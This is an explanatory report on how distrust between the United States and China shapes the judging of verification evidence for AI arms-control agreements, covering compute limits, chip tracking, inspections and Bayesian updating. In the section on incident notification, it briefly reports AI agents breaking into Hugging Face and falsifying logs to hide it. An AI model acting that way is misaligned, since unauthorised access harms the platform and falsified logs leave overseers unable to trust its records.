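# How Distrust of a Rival State Affects the Assessment of Verification Evidence for AI Arms Control

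## What an AI arms-control agreement would need to verify, and why distrust matters

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they hold or how they use them. Proposals for AI arms control would limit the training of very capable AI systems, limit military uses such as autonomous weapons, or require each side to notify the other of dangerous incidents. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems.

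Rivals seldom take each other's word on such matters, so an agreement between them would have to rest on evidence. *Monitoring* is collecting data about what a state is doing, through satellites, sensors, inspections, records or intelligence. *Verification* is judging from those data whether the state is in compliance, which means keeping the agreement. A satellite photograph of a new building with heavy cooling equipment is monitoring data. The conclusion that the building houses a forbidden project is a verification judgement, and two analysts looking at the same photograph may disagree about it. A *clean report* is a monitoring result that shows no violation, and an *alarm* is one that points to a violation, rightly or wrongly. *Distrust* is the belief, which may be correct, that a rival state is likely to break an agreement or deceive when it can gain by doing so.

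### What each kind of agreement would have to show

Developers give an AI model its abilities by training it, which means repeatedly adjusting it using large amounts of data. Training the most capable models takes enormous *compute*, or computing power, from specialised chips in data centres. An agreement could limit training by limiting compute, or in other ways. After leaders of several AI companies called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development, Leicht and Singer (2026) pointed out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry still had to agree on what a slower pace would mean. The standard might concern models' capabilities, how a company allocates its compute, or the balance between running existing models and building new ones.

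The choice matters because each version calls for different evidence. Under a cap on compute, an inspector would need to know where the chips are and roughly what they are doing. Under a cap on capability, someone would have to test the models, including unreleased ones. Under a rule about the balance of work, an inspector would need to examine the company's internal records. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested placing evaluators inside the companies, and Leicht describes them as independent third parties with access to internal models, logs and communications. That suggestion concerns companies under their own government. A state that admitted a rival's inspectors on the same terms would be showing them much of what the rival's spies are presumably trying to obtain. Singer considers verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but adds that the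 science is young and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

For military uses, much of the difficulty is in the wording. Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban the unpredictable ones and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But a drone under human control and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, so counting drones would do little to show whether a state was complying.

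A rule requiring humans to be involved in certain decisions is no easier to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is, in some sense, involved. Whether the officer's government is complying would depend on how the agreement defines involvement.

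Notifying the other country of AI incidents looks like the most modest proposal. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that gravely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

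Compliance with a duty to report incidents would be hard to verify because a compliant state would mostly send no notices. The absence of a notice may mean that nothing happened, that the government kept quiet, that the company never told the government, or that the company itself does not know. VOA, citing Reuters, described an incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying logs. A government could fail to report an incident like that without intending to deceive, and a rival would have trouble distinguishing this from deliberate concealment.

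### Why a state fears restraint that its rival does not share

Two states may both race even though each would prefer that neither did, because each has to consider what happens if it holds back and the other does not. In an invented example, a state gains 1, compared with having no agreement, if both sides hold back, and loses 9 if it holds back while its rival secretly carries on. If *p* is the chance that the rival cheats, the state's expected gain from the agreement is (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below one in ten. A state that puts the chance at one in five will refuse, although it would gain from an agreement that both kept. Monitoring can give the state grounds for a lower estimate of *p*, and it can give warning early enough to reduce the loss. If early warning cuts the loss from 9 to 3, the state can tolerate a chance of cheating of up to one in four.

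A related idea in international relations is the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. This reasoning applies beyond AI, but AI adds a widespread belief that a lead of some months could be decisive. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian inferred that they thought a larger lead was always better. If that is right, a finding that China had stopped at some agreed point would not by itself make Washington willing to stop too.

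President Trump drew a similar conclusion after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump put the American lead at a year or more, ruled out "putting on brakes", and said that a country in the lead does not open up its work to the other. Most forms of inspection would require the leading country to do so.

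China's fear takes a different form. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four attendees, that when the two governments discussed AI risk in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls on technology. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser during the talks, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal for limits as "a trap". This is an American official's interpretation of Chinese motives, but it fits Beijing's public response to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, which, as Leicht and Singer note, the Chinese foreign ministry described as "fearmongering".

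### What exists in December 2026

The diplomatic record is short. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Little followed until 2026, when American and Chinese officials explored setting up an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May because they were alarmed by Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic.

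At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and agreed to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They match closely in substance, but the American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but China's State Council kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless, but it concerns the one point that anybody could check at once. More seriously, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

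Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with details of the AI dialogue still on the agenda, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue would also cover good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Accounts of what the meeting produced differ. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. One of his sentences applies this rule to "any military decisions" that AI makes, but another applies it only to a "major military operation". A state could follow the narrower rule while breaking the broader one.

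In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The account does not mention a military agreement or the incident channel. VOA reported that Bessent's version appears in no written statement from the talks. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump announced after returning to Washington that there would also be "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what they would be or when they would be negotiated.

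Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference brought together the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Seven countries had proposed going straight to negotiations on a rulebook, and in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome. Because it is undecided whether the instrument will be binding, it is also unclear whether anyone will verify compliance with it.

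The latest developments do not change this. On 3 December the Trump administration met companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the year. Such auditors might one day supply the domestic reporting that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs. But the accord is between a government and companies, and as reported it gives other states no role in the checking. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to bring the G20 group of large economies to an AI "pact" at its summit in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

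No agreement between states that limits AI and provides for verification appears to be in force. The closest that Washington and Beijing have come to a new limit is the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, maintains that AI commitments cannot be verified.

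### How distrust bears on the evidence

Verification is meant to let states that distrust each other accept limits. But the people who judge the evidence share that distrust, and it may affect how they interpret the data. An official who is sure that the rival cheats can take a report that finds no violations as evidence that the rival is complying or that it has hidden the violation well.

Distrust might lead people to discount evidence, that is, to give it less weight because of who produced it or whom it concerns. It might also lead to *selective acceptance*, in which people accept evidence that fits their view of the rival and reject equally good evidence that does not. Qian argues that this kind of selectivity affects American debate, where anxiety over losing a race to China moves people to believe selective evidence that confirms their fear. The essay does not test this claim experimentally,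 and it concerns how strong China's AI is, whereas a verifier would be asking whether China had kept a promise.

Even if people do discount such evidence, they may be right to. An observer with good reasons to expect deception should be hard to persuade, so refusing to believe a clean report doesn't prove bias, and it takes some care to tell bias from justified doubt. A practical question is what could change such an observer's mind, whether better data, a different inspector or something in the rival's conduct.

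Most of the direct evidence on these questions comes from other weapons. Nuclear and chemical agreements have produced decades of inspections and disputed findings, but no AI agreement has yet produced a clean report or an alarm. Conclusions from those cases apply to AI only with caution, because inspectors can count missiles and sample nerve agent, while a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy. The chips that run it may also switch between serving a hospital and an army within a day.

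## What monitoring data could show about a rival's AI work

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on compute, because outsiders can observe and count computing hardware more easily than anything else that goes into a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that the chips needed for training fill large buildings, draw a lot of power, and are much harder to copy than data or algorithms. A single company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are still too weak to prove much about it to another party.

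No verified AI agreement is in force, so the evidence on how well these methods would work comes mostly from engineering analysis and expert estimates, along with occasional small trials between willing partners.

### A limit on training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement with numerical limits on AI training. They believe that AI far smarter than people could wipe out humanity, so they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone building it. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run involves. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the coalition would monitor the work. Smaller runs would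 need neither approval nor monitoring. The middle band gives a simple rule to use as an example, which is that developers must declare any training run above 10²² FLOP.

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²² FLOP in about seven hours.

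Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous abilities. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A fixed threshold would therefore permit more capable models every year, and lowering it to compensate would make it harder to verify. The draft also bans concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

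### From declaration to verdict

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the verification of such rules into four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work obey the rules? Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work? Are there large groups of chips that nobody declared? If all four answers are satisfactory, the state must be complying, at least in its large-scale work.

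In a hypothetical case, a company declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP at a data centre with 1,000 chips. Inspectors count the chips and compare them with a register. Sensors record how much power the chips use and how much data they exchange. The company saves copies of the model during training, and the inspectors later repeat short, randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result. The rival government also uses its own intelligence to look for undeclared data centres.

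The declared run would occupy the chips for about two weeks, which leaves the inspectors to account for the other half of the month. The company says it used the chips then to run existing models for customers. The site could perform roughly 10²⁴ operations in a month, so if the inspectors can confirm enough of this customer work to account for 95 per cent of the month's capacity, about 5 × 10²² operations remain unexplained. That is far too little for a banned run, but it is five times the threshold for declaring a run. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²² operations, the inspectors would have to account for about 99 per cent of capacity.

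Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this method compute accounting and point out that even an honest developer's report may not match the computation its chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer that reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may have used chips that performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An unexplained difference could therefore come from undeclared work or from ordinary engineering, and an official who distrusts the rival has some freedom to decide which.

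Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they do not propose to verify anything as small as the draft's lower limit. At the rate assumed above, 3,000 chips running for three months would perform nearly 10²⁵ operations, almost a thousand times the level at which the draft requires a declaration. An agreement could use their methods to control the largest training runs long before it could control the smaller ones.

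Governments would decide what the monitoring data show. Under the draft, the United States and China would form the initial governing council, and each would keep its own means of verification, so they could reach different conclusions from the same data. When findings are unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification before moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive access or a temporary halt at the site.

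### How ready the methods are

In their survey, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of methods. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means a method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means a method is politically intractable or technically very difficult. They also estimate how many years it would take to design a method and put it into use.

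| Evidence | What it could show | Who produces and handles it | Scher and Thiergart's rating | Whom a distrustful state must believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they are | Owners report; a central regulator keeps the register | High, under 1 year | The owners and the regulator |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | National agencies or commercial suppliers | High, under 1 year | Its own analysts, or the supplier |
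| Power and network sensors | Whether chip activity fits the declared work | Devices on site; the verifying side analyses the readings | High, 1–3 years | Whoever made and installed the devices |
| Records made by chips | Which model the chips were training | The chips save and sign snapshots; the verifying side checks them | Medium, 1–5 years | The chips' designer and manufacturer |
| Repeating parts of a run | That the training happened as declared | The developer supplies records; a trusted data centre repeats the work | Medium, 1–5 years | The operators of that data centre |
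| Inspections that count chips | That declared chips are in place | Inspectors | High, under 1 year | The inspectors and the list they work from |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | That test results apply to the real system | The developer runs it on secure hardware; an outsider compares digital fingerprints | Medium, 1–4 years | The hardware's maker and the evaluators |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of almost any rule | Staff speak to an international body | High, under 1 year | The staff, and that they were free to speak |
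| Human intelligence sources | Secret projects, sites or chip production | National agencies | High, under 1 year | Its own agencies; other states must believe the accuser |

These are estimates of how soon a method could be in use, and a method can be ready without proving much. They also assume political commitment on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. No government has made that kind of commitment, so a method rated "Under 1 year" in the November 2024 survey may still not exist.

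### Finding the chips

A chip register would rely on owners' reports, which other companies' records could confirm. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse logs. They rate this method as relatively established but low in effectiveness, because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership. They rate checks on customers' true identities as medium in effectiveness and on-site inspections as high. However, inspections are expensive and intrusive, and inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a reliable list of what should be there.

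Avellar and Grunewald wrote about methods for enforcing US export controls, though they expect the same methods to help with international agreements. A US government bureau, the exporting company, or an auditor accredited by that bureau would apply them, but the accreditation scheme does not exist yet. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept any of the three as neutral.

They also favour measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. They say this method could be running in about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart allowed two to four. The estimates probably differ partly because each pair had a different opponent in mind. Making smuggling more expensive is useful for export control even if some smugglers succeed, but Scher and Thiergart assume a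 state that might spend billions of dollars to defeat the system.

Public information already covers much of the world's stock of advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities holding 15 per cent of the 20.2 million most advanced chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these gaps may be harmless. But an official in Washington who suspects a secret Chinese project would see over a million chips attributed to China with no named owner, and public data could neither confirm nor rule out that suspicion.

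New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. To track chips from this supply chain, Chinese officials would depend heavily on records from companies in the United States and countries friendly to it. American officials would presumably want equally good records from China's own chipmakers.

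A state can collect satellite images without asking anyone. Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. They can find large sites reliably and smaller ones less so, and they may not be able to tell whether the computers inside are used for AI. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement that is not enough on its own to answer any of their four questions, even though the technology is ready.

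After comparing eight proposed agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared chips is the first part of verification to fail as the limits get lower, because small facilities are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The draft's limit of 16 chips is far below what a satellite could detect. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They reject a system based on voluntary declarations because they expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips.

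### Learning what the chips did

The most detailed evidence of what a chip has done would come from the chip itself. Some AI chips already have security features that can sign a digital certificate, and a future version might certify which code and data went into a model. But a state that relied on the certificate would be trusting everyone who designed the chip, made it or had physical access to it. Baker and colleagues think existing chips are unlikely to be secure enough, partly because researchers with small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert opinion on verification through hardware ranges from thinking it would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars to thinking it is impossible.

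Separate devices avoid some of this difficulty. Both countries could examine the design of a sensor or network recorder before anyone attached it to the chips, and the device could be much simpler than the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. Somebody would still have to compare this record with the declared work, and the method does not address undeclared sites.

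Inspectors could also rely on physical limits on how chips are connected. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, but a much smaller group can run an existing model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips and using cameras and inspections to confirm that the limits stay in place. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, and it requires no access to the developer's code. However, the limits might slow permitted work with images or video, and could become ineffective if training methods advance.

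Tests of models are less direct evidence of compliance with a rule about compute. They show what a model can do, from which an analyst might infer that it took more training than its developer declared. Developers can publish their own test results immediately, but Scher and Thiergart think these would inspire very little confidence. An outside evaluator would need to know that the model being tested was the one in use, and even a fair test may miss some of its capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot is encouraging about the technique, but the partners involved wanted it to work.

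### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. One consists of security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, with network recorders in one and sensors for power and similar measurements in the other. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which includes *national technical means*, the satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems of its own that a state uses to watch a rival without the rival's help. Each layer, if it worked fully, would answer all four questions.

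A government that wanted to cheat would look for the question on which it was least likely to be caught. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of exposing a violation on three of the four questions and a 30 per cent chance on the fourth. Its chance of catching such a government is then close to 30 per cent, and improving detection on the other three questions would barely raise it. Adding a second, independent method that also has a 30 per cent chance on the weak question would raise the figure to 51 per cent, because both methods would fail 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Three such methods would raise it to about 66 per cent.

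The calculation depends on the methods failing for unrelated reasons. A flaw in a chip would not affect an interview, and interviews might reveal that engineers had tampered with chips. Using varied methods also lets a distrustful state discount records from a foreign chipmaker and still give full weight to its own intelligence. But some observers believe that the rival government controls everything on its territory, including the equipment, the records and the staff. To them, five of the six layers may look like a single source, and only national intelligence would add much to it.

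The most ready layers rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect the hardware layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, whereas whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Many people might know about a violation. The published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Baker and colleagues still consider it unclear how effective these programmes would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. They add that automation could reduce the number of staff who know what is going on.

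If employees reported nothing, that would be as ambiguous as the absence of an incident notice, because some may be afraid to speak. An agreement that began soon would have to rely on testimony and intelligence, and an observer's opinion of the rival is likely to affect how convincing these seem.

### Proof of compliance can expose secrets

Better access would answer many of these doubts, but states have reasons to refuse it even when they are complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the monitoring in any agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

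They develop the argument in a mathematical model, in which one state may secretly arm and the other watches for it. Without inspections, and leaving aside the discount that the model applies to future gains, an agreement can hold if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value both sides save by having the agreement, G is what the cheating state gains from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to forfeit, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

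With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 5, G = 40 and k = 1, the temptation is 3, and τ must be at least 0.56. If national technical means would detect only 30 per cent of attempts, the states need inspections or some other form of access. But the inspecting state may also learn from this access where its rival is weak, which improves its prospects in a conflict and may tempt it to abandon the agreement. In the model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. This is optimistic for AI, because a state's compute accounts may easily fail to balance even when it reports honestly.

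Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence comes from weapons other than AI. They argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when the refusing state has other secrets to protect. A government that publishes intelligence about a rival's cheating may also reveal how it found out, and so lose the ability to detect the next violation.

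For AI, the severity of the conflict depends on what a state has to reveal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location and computing capacity of data centres may reveal strategic information, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Showing a rival what the chips are doing is much harder to accept, since an inspector who could read the code might also copy the finished model.

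Technology may eventually ease the problem. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the result, so an inspector might learn only that a training run was within the limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current versions would withstand every method available to a state. The two sides could also guard a data centre jointly. Scher and Thiergart observe that, until such arrangements are ready, greater access can often replace the missing technology. For example, inspectors could read the code. This would make verification possible sooner, but rivals are less likely to grant this kind of access than any other.

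### Why military software is harder to observe

Very little of this evidence would help verify compliance with a rule on military AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that existing arms-control verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that could show in advance whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

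Training compute is a poor indicator of military use. A limit on training runs could cover a very large model built for an army, but Baker and colleagues accept that small systems may be enough for many narrow military tasks. Training a program to recognise vehicles in a drone's camera images might take far less than 10²² FLOP. To find such a program, inspectors would have to examine the software itself, and they would learn only what was installed on the day they visited.

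The secrets are also more dangerous to share, because a rival that studied a weapon's software might learn how to defeat it. Some of these systems are among the most closely guarded that any government has. Fujimoto and Benz describe American plans for a command network that uses AI to interpret battlefield information and will also connect to nuclear command and control. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions, such as the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, would apply to networks like this, but either government seems unlikely to let the other's inspectors watch its officers at work in them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to *confidence-building measures*, in which states share information about their military AI without accepting limits on it. A distrustful government would then have to judge the rival's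 systems from the rival's own description and whatever its own spies could find out.

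## How far a clean report should move a distrustful observer

A clean report should lower an observer's suspicion if cheating would have made the report less likely. The size of the drop depends on what the observer believed beforehand and how good the monitor is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the two. The arithmetic is the same for missiles and data centres, but the experiments on whether people follow the rule come mostly from American domestic politics, not from arms control or AI.

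### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The rule is easiest to apply with odds. A 20 per cent chance of cheating means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, or 4. An observer's *prior* is the probability they give to cheating before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the rival is cheating, divided by how probable it is if the rival is complying. The rule is then

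odds of cheating after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when the rival is complying. A cheating rival then gets a clean report 10 per cent of the time and a complying rival 95 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean report is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. After a clean report, an official who had put the probability of cheating at 20 per cent should lower it to about 3 per cent (odds of 0.026), and one who had put it at 80 per cent should lower it to about 30 per cent (odds of 0.42).

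Both officials divided their odds by 9.5, so they responded equally to the report, but one is still ten times as suspicious as the other. If a poll found that hawks put the chance of cheating at 30 per cent and doves put it at 3 per cent, that would not show that the hawks had ignored the evidence.

A suspicious official may also doubt that the monitor works that well. The table shows how far a clean report should move an official who thinks it catches only 30 per cent of violations, with false alarms still at 5 per cent.

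| Chance of cheating before the report | Share of violations the observer thinks the monitor catches | After a clean report | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 3% | 82% |
| 20% | 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 99% |
| 80% | 30% | 75% | 96% |

In the last row, a clean report lowers the estimate by about 5 points, but an alarm would raise it by 16. This monitor misses most violations, so it will often find nothing even when the rival is cheating. It also rarely raises false alarms, so its alarms are informative. Accepting its alarms while giving little weight to its clean reports therefore does not by itself prove bias.

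An official who would become more suspicious after an alarm must become less suspicious after a clean report, if only slightly. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must match the average of the opinions they expect to hold later. The official in the last row should expect an alarm 25 per cent of the time, which would raise their suspicion by 16 points, and a clean report 75 per cent of the time, which would lower it by 5⅓ points. Weighted by those probabilities, each change comes to 4 points, so the two cancel out.

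Officials can also misread alarms. An alarm from the better monitor is 18 times as probable if the rival is cheating as if it is complying. An official who initially put the probability of cheating at 1 per cent should therefore raise it to about 15 per cent and conclude that the alarm is probably false. Concluding instead that cheating is 18 times as probable as compliance would be a mistake that *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) calls the prosecutor's fallacy. In one bridge case the paper calculates a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10¹⁹ in favour of cheating, but it notes that a high ratio doesn't generally guarantee a high probability of guilt.

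Nobody can supply a neutral prior probability that a rival is cheating. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models nuclear inspections, centring on whether the host country is cheating. The model's inputs include the inspecting nation's beliefs about which methods of cheating the host would use, and many of the numbers have little or no data behind them. An analysis of election audits in *vVote* (2014) has the same problem with the prior probability of fraud. It leaves that prior open and examines how the probability of fraud after a clean check varies with it. An AI inspectorate could likewise publish the probability of cheating after its inspection for a range of priors, and each government could look up the result for its own prior.

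### When more clean reports stop helping

Repeated clean reports soon overcome even strong suspicion if they are independent. With the better monitor, the official's suspicion falls from 80 per cent to 30 per cent after one report, 4 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after three. But reports from the same system are not fully independent, because they share its weaknesses and the rival may have tampered with all of them.

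Suppose the official sees a 50 per cent chance that the rival controls the data, in which case every report will be clean, and that follow-up checks clear any false alarms, so a complying rival always ends up with a clean record. A cheating rival will then have a clean record at least half the time. However many clean reports arrive, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.5, so the official's odds that the rival is cheating cannot fall below 2, which is a probability of about 67 per cent.

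This official's estimate would fall to 20 per cent only if the chance of control were about 6 per cent or less. Protecting the data against tampering would therefore lower that estimate far more than collecting data more often.

Without the follow-up checks, a perfect record can become suspicious. An honest monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would give a complying rival twenty clean reports in a row only 36 per cent of the time. If the official thinks the rival is equally likely to control the data whether or not it is cheating, the estimated probability of cheating falls to 68 per cent after two reports, then climbs to about 75 per cent after twenty.

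*Too good to be true*, a post on a statistics blog, discusses similar research on police line-ups. The researchers concluded that as more witnesses unanimously picked a suspect, the chance that they were right fell until it was no better than a guess. The blogger did not believe this and suspected that it assumed independence. The figure of 75 per cent also assumes independence. If most false alarms had a single cause, such as an accounting convention that engineers have since corrected, a long run of clean reports would be unremarkable.

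### How sure a state needs to be

An official who believes a clean report may still reject the agreement. For the invented state that stood to gain 1 or lose 9, the limit was a one in ten chance of cheating. More generally, if *G* is the gain from an agreement that both sides keep and *L* the loss from undetected cheating, a state should accept only if the chance of cheating, *p*, is low enough that

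*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss is four times the gain, an official should accept the agreement only if the chance of cheating is below 20 per cent. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the limit is 1 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 3 per cent should therefore accept the agreement in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though they believe the report equally in both. A refusal caused by high stakes can look like distrust.

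For AI, the belief that a short lead could be decisive makes *L* very large. If the limit on the probability of cheating is 1 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, an official who initially put that probability at 20 per cent would need a clean report from a monitor that catches about 96 per cent of violations, and one who started at 80 per cent would need a monitor that catches about 99.8 per cent. Few of the methods proposed for AI seem likely to reach that soon. Pollsters and negotiators who want to know whether people believe a report should ask about the probability of cheating separately from support for the agreement.

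The rule treats the chance of cheating as fixed, but good monitoring also discourages cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries that agree to pause AI development. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. In Gan's example, its payoff is 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and both resume racing. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth no more than complying (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

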